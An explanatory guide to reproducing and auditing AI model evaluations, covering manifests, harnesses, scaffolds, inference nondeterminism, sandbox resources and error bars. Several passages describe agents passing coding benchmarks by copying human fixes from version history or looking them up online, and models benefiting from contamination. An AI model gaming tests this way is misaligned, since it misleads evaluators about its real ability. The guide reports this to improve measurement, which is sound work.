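# Reproducible and auditable AI model evaluations: what to report, what omissions can signal, and how to check the claims

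## What an AI evaluation reports and what it means to reproduce or audit it

An AI model evaluation gives a model a set of tasks, grades its outputs and combines the grades into a score. The tasks may be science questions, bugs in real software, or conversations with a simulated airline customer. A *benchmark* is a set of test data and a scoring rule that researchers share to compare models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, uses roughly this definition.

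Many people act on these scores. Developers put them in launch announcements, and Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to score well on a single benchmark. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators use benchmarks when deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risk. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the users of evaluation reports. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts how poor results on a US defence agency's speech test in 1987 helped bring on a long slump in AI funding, and how a neural network's win on the ImageNet image test in 2012 helped end it.

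Few of these readers see the evaluation being run. They get a number and some text about it, and what they can conclude from the number depends on how the evaluator produced it.

### One score from start to finish

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well a model repairs software. The evaluator collects 500 bug reports from public code projects, gives each one to the model once, and runs tests on the code it returns. The code passes for 300 of the bugs, so the evaluator reports a 60% pass rate.

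Each of the 500 tasks is an *item*, and evaluators may run different numbers of items under the same benchmark name. SWE-bench Verified, a real benchmark similar to the invented one, has 500 bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that the research organisation runs 484 of them because the other 16 do not work reliably on its machines. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. In the invented case, dropping 16 tasks would raise the score from 60% to 62.0% (300 of 484) if the model had failed all 16, or lower it to 58.7% (284 of 484) if the model had passed them all.

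The *harness* is the software that puts each item into a prompt, presents it to the model, collects the output and has a grader score it. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compared four public harnesses for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. It found differences in the prompt wording, system message and default temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on one open model, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but with so few questions, chance alone could have produced that spread.

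A report needs to identify the model by more than its product name. GPT-4o, for example, covers several dated versions. For models with downloadable weights, the report also needs to name the company that hosts the model. Epoch AI ran the same open models through different hosts and got different scores. Some hosts cut answers short. One host never received the correct setting for reasoning effort (how much the model works through a problem before it answers), so the model scored the same at all three effort levels.

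To repair software, a model has to open files and run commands. It does this through a *scaffold*, the prompts, tools and control loop that let it act as an agent. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Evaluators often adjust scaffolds, prompts and settings on purpose to bring out what a model can do. This is called *elicitation*, and how far to take it depends on the question the evaluation is meant to answer. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the government bodies in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends keeping the grading identical across models but allows the prompts to vary when the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best.

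The *grader* decides whether an output is correct. In the coding example it is a suite of tests; elsewhere it may be a text-matching rule, a person or a second language model. The evaluator then combines the grader's decisions into one score. The simplest way is to divide passes by tasks, but the result doesn't show how consistently a model solves each task. For example, two models could both average 60% on 500 tasks, one by solving the same 300 on every attempt and the other by having a 60% chance on each task. If the evaluator allows five attempts and counts a task only when all five succeed, the first model still scores 60% and the second drops to about 8%. If one success in five is enough, the second rises to 99%. A headline score of 60% could describe either model, and the reader needs to know the counting rule as well as the number.

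### Reproduction, replication and audit

*Reproduction* means getting the same result, within stated error, from the same model, items and procedure. *Replication* means testing the same claim with new items, new code or other models. An *audit* checks a claim against the records behind it, with or without a rerun. The main record is the *log* of a run, which holds its inputs, outputs, tool calls, errors, settings and grading decisions.

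Usage varies between fields, and some authors swap "reproducibility" and "replicability". *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) uses "replicability" for getting the same results from the same data and model. The definitions here are closer to those of the Association for Computing Machinery, where reproducibility means that an independent group gets the result with the original authors' materials, and replicability means that it does so with its own. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) adopts the same definitions and finds that rerunning a study on a commercial model often fits neither term, since the model may have changed in the meantime.

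The phrase "within stated error" matters because a language model's answers to the same prompt vary. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* proposes that a rerun succeeds if it recovers the same distribution of results, rather than identical output. In the coding example, a model with a 60% chance of success on every task would typically land within about 11 successes of its average of 300, so a second run with 291 successes would not suggest a problem.

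A result can pass one of these checks and fail another. Suppose a bug in the coding example's tests makes them reject correct fixes on 40 tasks. Anyone who reruns the evaluator's code will get about 300 again, because that code includes the bug. A team that writes its own tests for the same tasks will get about 340, or 68%. An auditor who only counts the recorded passes will confirm the 300, but one who reads the rejected code will find the bug.

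Errors of this kind turn up in well-known benchmarks. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) list a scoring bug that understated one model's performance by 16% on HCAST, a set of tasks for agents, and an overly strict numerical check that understated another's by 17% on CORE-Bench, which has agents reproduce published research. They also judged 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline, a customer-service test, to be faulty because some answer keys contradicted the airline's written policy, some instructions were ambiguous, and some database entries or grading rules were wrong. When they removed those 25 tasks, the average share of tasks on which an agent succeeded five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0% across 13 agents. Both percentages correspond to about ten tasks, so the agents almost never passed a faulty task five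 times in a row. Faithfully rerunning the original 50 tasks, however many times, would have reproduced the lower figure.

An honest score can also be impossible to reproduce. If the developer withdraws the model a month after the report, nobody can rerun the evaluation, though an auditor with the logs can still recount the passes and run the tests again on the saved code. Incomplete materials also prevent reproduction. Angermeir and colleagues looked at 85 articles from two software engineering conferences in 2024 and picked out the 18 that used OpenAI models and appeared to supply their code and data. Only five were complete enough to run. None reproduced fully, two seemed to reproduce in part, and three did not reproduce. That is a poor record for the field, but it is weak evidence against any single author, because an outsider can't easily tell whether the cause is a missing file, a changed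 model or a wrong result.

A report can also pass an audit but fail replication, or the reverse. An audit of the logs may confirm all 300 successes while the model manages only 45% on newly written bug reports, perhaps because its training data included the public fixes for the old ones. The presence of test items or answers in training data is called *contamination*. In the reverse case, the logs may show 280 passes where the report has 300, while another team happens to get 61% on new tasks. The claim about the model then holds up even though the report's count for its own run is wrong.

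*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites large studies of the social and behavioural sciences. In those studies, knowing whether a finding held up when the same analysis was repeated was almost no help in predicting whether it would hold up on new data. The studies cover research on people, so the exact figures may not apply to benchmarks. The paper's advice still applies: treat the checks as distinct kinds of evidence, not as successive levels of a single scale.

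### Diagnostics and undisclosed shortcuts

A *diagnostic* is a secondary result that helps a reader judge whether to trust the main score. If 40 of the 200 failures in the coding example were refusals, the model succeeded on 65% of the 460 tasks it attempted. A reader who cares more about ability than willingness would want that figure, and needs the refusal rate to calculate it. Kirgis and colleagues describe how the UK's AI Security Institute found that it had been underestimating models on a cybersecurity test because of refusals. Two other diagnostics are the number of tasks that ended in a technical error and the rate at which an automatic grader agrees with human graders. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking automatic graders against people on a representative sample.

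An *undisclosed methodological shortcut* is a choice by the evaluator that changes the score, or what the score means, and that the report leaves out. The definition covers haste, ignorance and intent because a reader usually cannot tell them apart. The choice need not be a bad one. Epoch AI drops 16 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, but it gives the number and the reason, and it estimates that leaving out the same tasks would move GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. An evaluator who dropped 16 tasks and reported only a percentage would be taking an undisclosed shortcut even if the effect were just as small, and the reader would have no way to know its size.

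Tested models also take shortcuts. An agent with a bug to fix may find the human programmer's solution in the project's version history and copy it. The tests pass, and a pass/fail score counts this as a success. Suppose 25 of the 300 successes were copied. An evaluator who reads the logs can report 300 passes, 25 of them copied, and let readers decide whether 60% or 55% answers their question. Without that check, the evaluator will report 60% as a measure of repair skill. Skipping the check is then the evaluator's own shortcut, because it changes what the score means and the report doesn't disclose it. An evaluator who finds the copying and leaves it out of the report takes the same shortcut with less excuse.

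Even evaluators who didn't know that copying was possible can disclose the gap by saying in one sentence that nobody reviewed the logs. Evaluators can also help prevent copying. Epoch AI, for example, deletes the later version history and blocks network access before a run. Some people argue that copied solutions should count as successes because finding the answer is itself a skill. Kirgis and colleagues answer that an evaluation exists to predict how an agent will behave in practice, and a success that depends on a leftover file may not recur in a different environment. On either view, readers need the count of copied solutions to know which skill the model used.

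### Complete reporting and a sound test

A report can disclose everything the evaluator did and still describe a test that measures the wrong thing. Full disclosure therefore doesn't establish *validity*, which is whether the score supports the conclusion people draw from it. The International Network points out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to show internal validity (roughly, that the model got its score for the reasons the evaluator supposes), external validity (that the result carries over to real conditions) and, separately, reproducibility.

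An evaluation can be thoroughly documented and still use a benchmark that the evaluator considers flawed, as with Epoch AI's evaluation on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's tasks are public, and three software developers reviewed each one before release. Epoch AI publishes its prompt, tools, token limits, excluded tasks and a dated list of changes, but it also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI, which released SWE-bench Verified, described the benchmark's faults in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Most often, the tests required details that the task never mentioned. In one case, they import a function by a particular name, so a correct fix that uses any other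 name fails. Other tests check for features that the task description leaves out.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI selected, which were ones a strong model had trouble with. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could pass those 82 legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. OpenAI also found contamination. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of the official fixes for certain tasks, and GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI concluded that further gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it during training, and it stopped reporting the score.

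Finding these two problems took engineers reading the tests and a separate experiment on what the models remembered. Even full details of the prompts and settings would not have revealed either one. A test without these faults might still not answer a buyer's question. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which project maintainers would have rejected nearly half of the solutions that passed SWE-bench's tests, often over code quality and readability.

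Outsiders can check OpenAI's examples because the tasks and the official fixes are public. A company that reports 60% on a private set of 500 bugs may have built a better test, with less risk of contamination, but readers have to take its word for that.

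## Recording the conditions of a run

Anyone checking a pass rate later has to work from what the evaluator saved. Much of that fits in one file, a *manifest*, which lists the model, code, test items and settings used in a run. The list has to be detailed because a single setting can change a score by more than the usual gap between competing models.

In an extreme case, Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran the model Qwen3-8B on 1,319 school mathematics problems and changed only the cap on answer length. The model scored 0.08% with a cap of 8 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and 93.18% with a cap of 1,024. A cap of 8 is unrealistic for a mathematics test, but a cap of 256 could easily carry over from an older test with short answers, and at 256 the model scored 51.55%.

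### The model, its host and its software

For a hosted model, the evaluator should save the dated identifier in the request, the identifier the server returns, and the date of the run. For a model with downloadable weights, the equivalent is a *commit hash*, a string of letters and digits that the version-control program Git calculates from a saved set of files, so two people with the same hash have the same files.

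The record should also include the host. Besides the cut-off answers and the lost effort setting, Epoch AI found hosts that enforced a lower output limit than they advertised, and others that rejected requests that arrived too fast. Epoch AI counted rejected requests as wrong answers in this comparison, so those hosts' scores fell for a reason unrelated to the model. Scores can also depend on the type of connection. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax, an AI developer, reports a 23-point difference on τ-Bench between its own interface and the standard one, and that OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface.

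Evaluators who run a model on their own machines use an *inference engine*, the program that loads the weights and generates text. Verma cites a 2026 study by Pape and colleagues in which one model's accuracy on a school mathematics test varied by 16.6 points across five engines, even though the weights, prompts, precision and hardware were identical. Some of the gap came from default settings that a careful user could correct, and some came from rounding. Among papers with locally run models and no released code, only about 36% named the engine.

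### Prompts and sampling settings

A model receives each question along with a system prompt that gives general instructions, a template that marks who is speaking, and the wording of the task. The evaluator should save all of this text exactly as the model received it. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which describes more than 500 benchmark runs across 14 models, reports that agents often handled real faults such as timeouts but could fail when someone reworded an instruction without changing its meaning.

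Some prompts also contain worked examples, sample questions with their answers. These show the model how to approach a task and format its answer. The format alone can raise a score if the grader searches for a fixed pattern. The manifest should give the number of examples, their text and their order, or state that there were none.

Temperature has a large effect in some tests and almost none in others. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small models on three sets of mathematics problems. Changing the temperature moved accuracy by up to 15%, and changing top-p, which restricts the model to its most likely next tokens, moved it by up to 8%. Two of the sets have only 30 and 40 questions, so one more correct answer adds about three points. *ToolFailBench* (2026) found that one model scored 75.47% at temperature zero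 and 75.60% at a higher setting on a 1,000-task test of tool use. Evaluators can't be sure in advance how much temperature will matter, and recording it takes seconds.

A model may run at a different temperature from the one requested. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) requested 0.5 for every model, but two OpenAI reasoning models accepted only 1.0. For Kimi K2.5, whose documentation lists a fixed temperature, the intermediary service did not report the value it applied. A manifest therefore needs separate entries for the requested and applied values, with "unknown" where the host doesn't disclose the applied value. *JudgeArena* (2026), a framework for evaluations that use language models as graders, also saves the default settings that the user didn't change, because the defaults may differ in a later version of the software.

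### Effort, limits, tools and safeguards

Higher reasoning effort usually improves results, but it also uses more of the length limit. When Verma switched reasoning on and kept a cap of 256 tokens, the model used all of them on reasoning and wrote no final answer. It still scored 8.4%, presumably because the answer extractor found some correct numbers in the reasoning. Verma recommends reporting the cap, the lengths of the answers, the conditions that end an answer and the share of answers that hit the cap. That share is the most useful diagnostic. In the runs without reasoning, 59.2% of answers hit the 256-token cap. With a 512-token cap, only 3.0% did, and the score was already 92.04%.

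Agents also work under limits on steps, time and cost. Kirgis and colleagues cite cybersecurity tests in which success rose steadily with each tenfold increase in tokens. In other tests they cite, slightly faster agents scored much higher because time limits cut off the slower ones. They also cite cases where adding a missing tool improved performance by more than 10%, so a manifest should list the tools as well as the scaffold's name and version.

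Internet access can matter more than any of these. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, tested agents on SWE-bench Pro, another software benchmark, first with access to the internet and each project's version history, then with the history sealed and the internet restricted. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Cursor also found that Opus had looked up the fix in 63% of its successes, which account for about 55 of its original 87.1 points. Its score fell by only 14 points, so it could apparently solve most of those tasks without looking anything up. Cursor changed both conditions together, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed.

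Safeguards lower a score when they make the model refuse a task it could have done, as with the 40 refusals in the coding example. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to record whether safeguards were on and why, and to describe any attempt to bypass them, including its effect.

### Items and graders

A benchmark's name doesn't specify which items were used, as the different subsets of SWE-bench Verified show, and maintainers may change the items later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. If the maintainers repair or remove them, scores from before and after the change will measure different things under the same name.

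The evaluator should therefore save the dataset version and the identifier of every item. The lists from two runs are easy to compare with a *hash*, a short code that a program calculates from data and that changes if any character of the data changes. JudgeArena calculates a hash of the item list that ignores the order of the items, so two runs with the same hash covered the same items. To detect whether someone edited a question but kept its identifier, the evaluator also needs a hash of the items' full text and answer keys.

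The grader should be documented as carefully as the model. Verma scored the same set of answers with three different rules for extracting the final number from each answer, and the scores ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%. If the grader is a language model, the manifest should list its version, settings and prompt alongside those of the tested model, and Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include the grader's input, rubric and decision.

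The International Network recommends giving each version of an evaluation a three-part number, such as 1.0.0, to keep track of changes to graders and items. The first part changes with a redesign, the second with an addition and the third with a bug fix. Scores from before and after a bug fix may not be comparable. Repairing the faulty tests imagined for the coding example would add 8 points to the score but change only the third part of the version number.

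### Why answers vary at temperature zero

On most servers, the same prompt can produce different answers even at temperature zero, where a model always outputs the token to which it gives the highest probability. This happens because of how computers add numbers. *ToolFailBench* describes its Claude runs as deterministic solely because they used temperature zero.

To rank the possible next tokens, a model adds up long lists of numbers. A computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the total can depend on the order in which it adds them. Suppose a computer kept only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234, which it rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 has the same result. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240.

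The order of addition depends on how busy the server is, because the server processes several users' requests together in a *batch*. The small programs that do the arithmetic on its chips, called *kernels*, divide the work differently for different batch sizes. In a large batch, each core of a chip can add up a whole list by itself. In a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the kernel splits each list among several cores and combines their subtotals. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the total.

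Such a small change matters when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows the point where two answers from the same model first differ. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Each run then continues from a different text, so the answers can end up very different.

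Researchers disagree about why the order changes. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to the scheduling of parallel threads on the chip. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argues that this can't be the main cause, because repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data 1,000 times gives results identical to the last bit, even on a chip running many threads in parallel. On this view, a server would return the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests, but the set varies because other people's requests arrive at random, and no single user can see or control them.

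The lab tested the explanation in September 2025. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature zero, and got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The lab then repeated the test with *batch-invariant* kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

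Batch-invariant kernels make the server slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 seconds with an improved version of the kernels, about 62% longer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, another inference engine, adopted the kernels. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports a slowdown of about 34% in SGLang and describes LLM-42, a project that enforces identical answers only for the requests that need them. The kernels don't remove differences between types of chip or versions of software, and a customer of a commercial service can't install them.

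How much these conditions change a score depends mostly on the number of items. Yuan and colleagues ran models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. For one reasoning model, the standard deviation of the scores was 9.15 points on AIME'24, which has 30 questions, and 1.04 points on the larger MATH500. When they used 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, the standard deviations fell to 0 and 0.12 points. Agent test scores also vary for reasons other than rounding. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified. Even at temperature zero, they found standard deviations above 1.5 points, or seven to eight tasks out of 500, between single-run scores.

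An evaluator who controls the machine should record the chip type and count, the numerical precision, the engine version and the batch size. A short trial can show whether batching changes the output. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) ran eight cases both in batches of four and one at a time. The results differed on seven of the eight, so it abandoned batching, the faster method. Evaluators who use a commercial service have to rely on repeated runs instead.

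### Computing resources in agent tests

The performance of an agent that writes and runs programs also depends on the computer it uses. Anthropic measured this effect in 2026 after its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, did not match the public leaderboard. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* traces the mismatch to memory and processor limits. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed each task that amount but shut it down as soon as it used more, while the leaderboard's system allowed brief overruns.

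Anthropic then ran the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six configurations, from the strict ceiling to no ceiling at all. The share of tasks that failed because of infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the success rate rose by 6 points. Most of that rise had little to do with the errors. Tripling the allowance cut errors to 2.1% but changed the success rate by no more than chance could explain, since most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond triple the allowance, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost 4, because agents could now use methods that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a large collection of Python packages, and under tight limits they run out of memory before writing any code of their own. Other models program the mathematics directly and need far less memory.

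The test became more stable without becoming easier up to about three times the recommended resources, and became easier beyond that. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points across 227 problems. Anthropic recommends setting and reporting two numbers for each task, the guaranteed resources and the level at which the system shuts the task down. It also advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points until the evaluators have documented and matched their configurations. The company tested the effect rigorously only on its own models, though the mechanism should apply to any agent. It noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because of traffic on the model's servers, but didn't measure this formally.

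### Degraded serving

A host may run a model in a way that makes it perform worse than its developer intended. One common cause is *quantisation*, storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory. The programmer Simon Willison observes that even knowing a host's level of quantisation may not be enough to predict the model's performance. Another cause is a low limit on text length. Epoch AI found that the open model gpt-oss-120B needs more than 32,000 tokens to answer GPQA-Diamond properly, and dropped hosts that allowed fewer.

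A faulty chat template can distort results even more. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to run Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 model on vLLM, a widely used inference engine, and match the results of the developer's own service. In a test of tool calling, the official service made 1,286 successful calls and the vLLM setup made 218. The largest fault was a missing marker at the end of the prompt. Without it, the prompt didn't signal the start of the model's reply, so the model continued the conversation as plain text. After Moonshot AI corrected the template files, successful calls rose to about 1,000. The model's name stayed the same, so only the commit hash of its files shows whether an evaluator had the corrected template.

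The author found the fault by comparing results with official ones, a check the International Network recommends before any full run. Moonshot AI has since built a tool for this check. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that wrong sampling settings caused many of the odd benchmark scores its users complained about. The tool first checks whether a host enforces the right settings, then tests for particular faults. For example, a five-minute test covers image input, and a long mathematics test reveals quantisation damage that short answers would hide. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each. Moonshot AI publishes its own scores for comparison, with the temperature, top-p and token limit used for each.

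A check on a small number of items catches only large faults. On 50 items with a true score of 60%, the typical chance error is about 7 points, enough to hide the effect of mild quantisation but not that of a broken template. An evaluator who keeps changing settings until the score matches the developer's no longer has an independent measurement, so the manifest should list each change and the reason for it.

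### A manifest for the 300-of-500 run

The table shows a completed manifest for the invented coding evaluation, with the hashes shortened. The last column marks what to save when time is short. NIST's draft guidance and other published checklists also recommend that evaluators document settings like those in the manifest.

| Field | Recorded value | Cost to record | Essential? |
|---|---|---|---|
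| Run purpose | Final run; prompt tuned on 60 other bug reports | Seconds | Yes |
| Dates | 2–3 November 2026 | Automatic | Yes |
| Model | Requested and returned: example-model-2026-09-15 | Automatic | Yes |
| Host and interface | Developer's own service, standard chat interface | Seconds | Yes |
| Serving hardware and precision | Unknown; host does not disclose them | Seconds | No |
| Evaluation version | 1.2.0 | Seconds | No, if the commit is saved |
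| Code and settings file | Commit 4e7a91c; no uncommitted changes | One command | Yes |
| Sandbox image | Digest sha256:91d0…7aa2 | One command | Yes |
| Items | List of 500 identifiers, sha256:c35b…08fe; full text and tests, sha256:2a6d…e914 | A few lines of code | Yes |
| Prompts | Full text saved; no worked examples | Automatic | No, if the logs are complete |
| Sampling | Temperature 1.0 requested, applied value unknown; top-p left at default; no seed; one attempt per item | Seconds | No, if in the settings file |
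| Reasoning effort | High | Seconds | No, if in the settings file |
| Limits | 32,000 tokens per reply; 100 steps and 60 minutes per task; 14 tasks hit a limit | Seconds, plus a short script for the count | No, if in the settings file |
| Scaffold and tools | Version 2.3.1; command line and file editor | Seconds | No, if the commit covers them |
| Internet and version history | Internet blocked; later history deleted | Minutes to test | Yes |
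| Sandbox resources | 4 processor cores; 8 GB of memory guaranteed, shutdown at 24 GB | Minutes | Yes |
| Safeguards | Host's defaults on; no attempt to bypass them | Seconds | Yes, if not the defaults |
| Grader | Each project's tests, version 1.2.0; no language model | Seconds | No, if the commit covers it |
| Logs | 500 complete logs, sha256:6f12…b7d3 | Storage, and a check for private data | Yes |

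The *digest* of a sandbox image is a hash of the packaged files and software in which the agent works. Recording the digest is safer than recording a label such as "latest", because the image's owner can move the label to a different image. Recording the run's purpose distinguishes it from debugging and development runs, which might otherwise end up in the reported result. Tuning the prompt on other bug reports keeps the evaluator from fitting it to the 500 that count toward the result.

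Matching hashes prove that two people have the same files, but as *OracleProto* (2026) points out, they don't guarantee that a hosted model or web page will be unchanged when someone queries it again. A commit hash also misses any changes the evaluator didn't commit. Git can warn of these, but its warning may be too vague to help. In *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), all eight main runs carry the warning, and the researchers had to use file dates to argue that the cause was four unrelated analysis scripts. The manifests in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) avoid this problem by listing the exact files. A script also checks every manifest against a required format.

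An evaluator with only ten minutes to record a run's conditions should save what nobody can reconstruct later. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* gives version numbers for two software packages, recovered after the runs, but its manifest marks the driver versions and the full hashes of the weights as missing. Most settings in the table need no separate entry if the evaluator keeps them in a file under version control instead of typing them in at launch. Complete logs take the most storage, but an evaluator who discards them can't recover them by rerunning the model.

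## Reporting uncertainty, repeated runs and discarded attempts

A second run under the coding example's manifest would probably not give exactly 300 passes again, and neither would a run on 500 different bug reports. The *standard error* is the typical size of this chance error in a reported average. For a share p of correct answers on n independent items, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 300 of 500, that is √(0.6 × 0.4/500), or 2.2 percentage points. The range within 1.96 standard errors of the score is a 95% confidence interval, here about 56% to 64%. A sound method produces intervals that contain the true value about 95 times in 100.

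In a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16% reported any statistics (cited in Arawjo, 2026, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*).

### Chance in the items and chance in the answers

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates two sources of error. One is the choice of items, since the evaluator could have drawn other, equally suitable ones. The other is the model's answers, which can differ between attempts. The squared standard error is the variance in the model's chance of success across items plus the average variance of its scores on a single item, all divided by the number of items.

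The two models described earlier both average 60%, but one solves the same 300 tasks every time and the other has a 60% chance on each task. After one run, both scores have a standard error of 2.2 points. For the first model, all of that error comes from the choice of tasks, so further runs add no information. For the second, it all comes from randomness in the answers, and averaging five runs cuts it to 1.0 point. Most models fall in between. In Miller's example, where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across items, two answers per item reduce the variance by a third compared with one answer, and four reduce it by half. More answers per item can never reduce it by more than two thirds, so a larger reduction requires more items.

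Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to steady the score, because it doesn't reliably make the answers identical and can change the average. Suppose that at its normal temperature, a model's chance of being right on a true/false test varies evenly from one third to 100% across questions, so it averages 67%. If setting the temperature to zero made it always give its likelier answer, it would be right on every question where its chance was above one half, and would score 75%.

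Rerunning a test shows how much the score varies because the model's answers change from run to run. In the SWE-bench Verified runs that Bjarnason and colleagues collected, the best and worst of ten runs with the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent and its settings. An improvement of two or three points between single runs could therefore easily be due to chance.

### Small tests

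ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. The plain formula gives a standard error of 3.8 points and an interval of about 76% to 90%. ISED's figures match the Wilson interval, a standard alternative that is more reliable in small samples. The difference is minor here but grows for scores near 0% or 100%. For a model that gets 20 out of 20, the plain formula gives a standard error of zero and so an interval containing only 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

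The plain interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which makes averages of many items follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, find that CLT-based error bars are usually too small for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. A common substitute is the *bootstrap*, which redraws items from the sample many times and measures how much the average moves. Based on simulations, Arawjo also warns against the bootstrap for tests with fewer than 100 items, and has written software that does not calculate any statistics for fewer than 15.

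### Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose a second model answers 87 of the same 100 questions correctly. Its Wilson interval is 79% to 92%, which overlaps the first model's. ISED points out that when intervals overlap, there may be no statistical reason to think either model is better. But overlap is only a rough test, because it ignores that both models answered the same questions. If they tend to miss the same questions, an unusually hard set lowers both scores, and much of that effect cancels out in the difference between them.

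If the two scores are treated as independent, their difference has a standard error of √(3.76² + 3.36²), or 5.0 points. A *paired comparison* uses the difference between the models on each question. Suppose both models solve the same 80 questions, only the first solves 3, only the second solves 7, and neither solves the other 10. Each question counts as +1 if only the second model solves it, −1 if only the first does, and 0 otherwise. The average is 0.04 and the variance is 0.10 − 0.04², or 0.0984, so the standard error is √(0.0984/100), or 3.1 points.

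That is a large reduction, but it still isn't enough to show which model is better. The 95% interval for the second model's lead runs from about −2 to +10 points. The models scored differently on only ten questions, and ten fair coin tosses would split 7–3 or more unevenly about a third of the time. If the proportions stayed the same, an evaluator would need about 480 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Miller recommends doing this calculation, called a power analysis, before the run.

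Pairing requires item-by-item results, which many reports don't include. Without them, readers can use a rule of thumb from Wang (2025), *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, based on more than 100,000 pairs of models. With one answer per item, the paired standard error of a difference is usually close to the standard error of a single model's score. In the coding example that is 2.2 points, so a rival would need to lead by more than about 4 points for the difference to be distinguishable from noise. Averaging several answers to each item reduces the noise further. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 items, Wang puts the smallest detectable difference at 11 points with neither method, 8 with pairing alone and 2 to 4 with both.

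### Related items

All these formulas assume independent items. Many tests break that assumption because they include several questions about one passage or one problem translated into several languages. A model that misreads a passage will probably get several of the questions about it wrong, so ten questions on one passage provide less information than ten on separate passages.

Miller's remedy is a *clustered* standard error. For every pair of items in the same group, it multiplies the two scores' deviations from the average and adds the product to the variance. If items in a group always succeed or fail together, each group counts as a single item. If they are unrelated, the products tend to cancel and the ordinary formula holds. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the adjustment raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics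 problems in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

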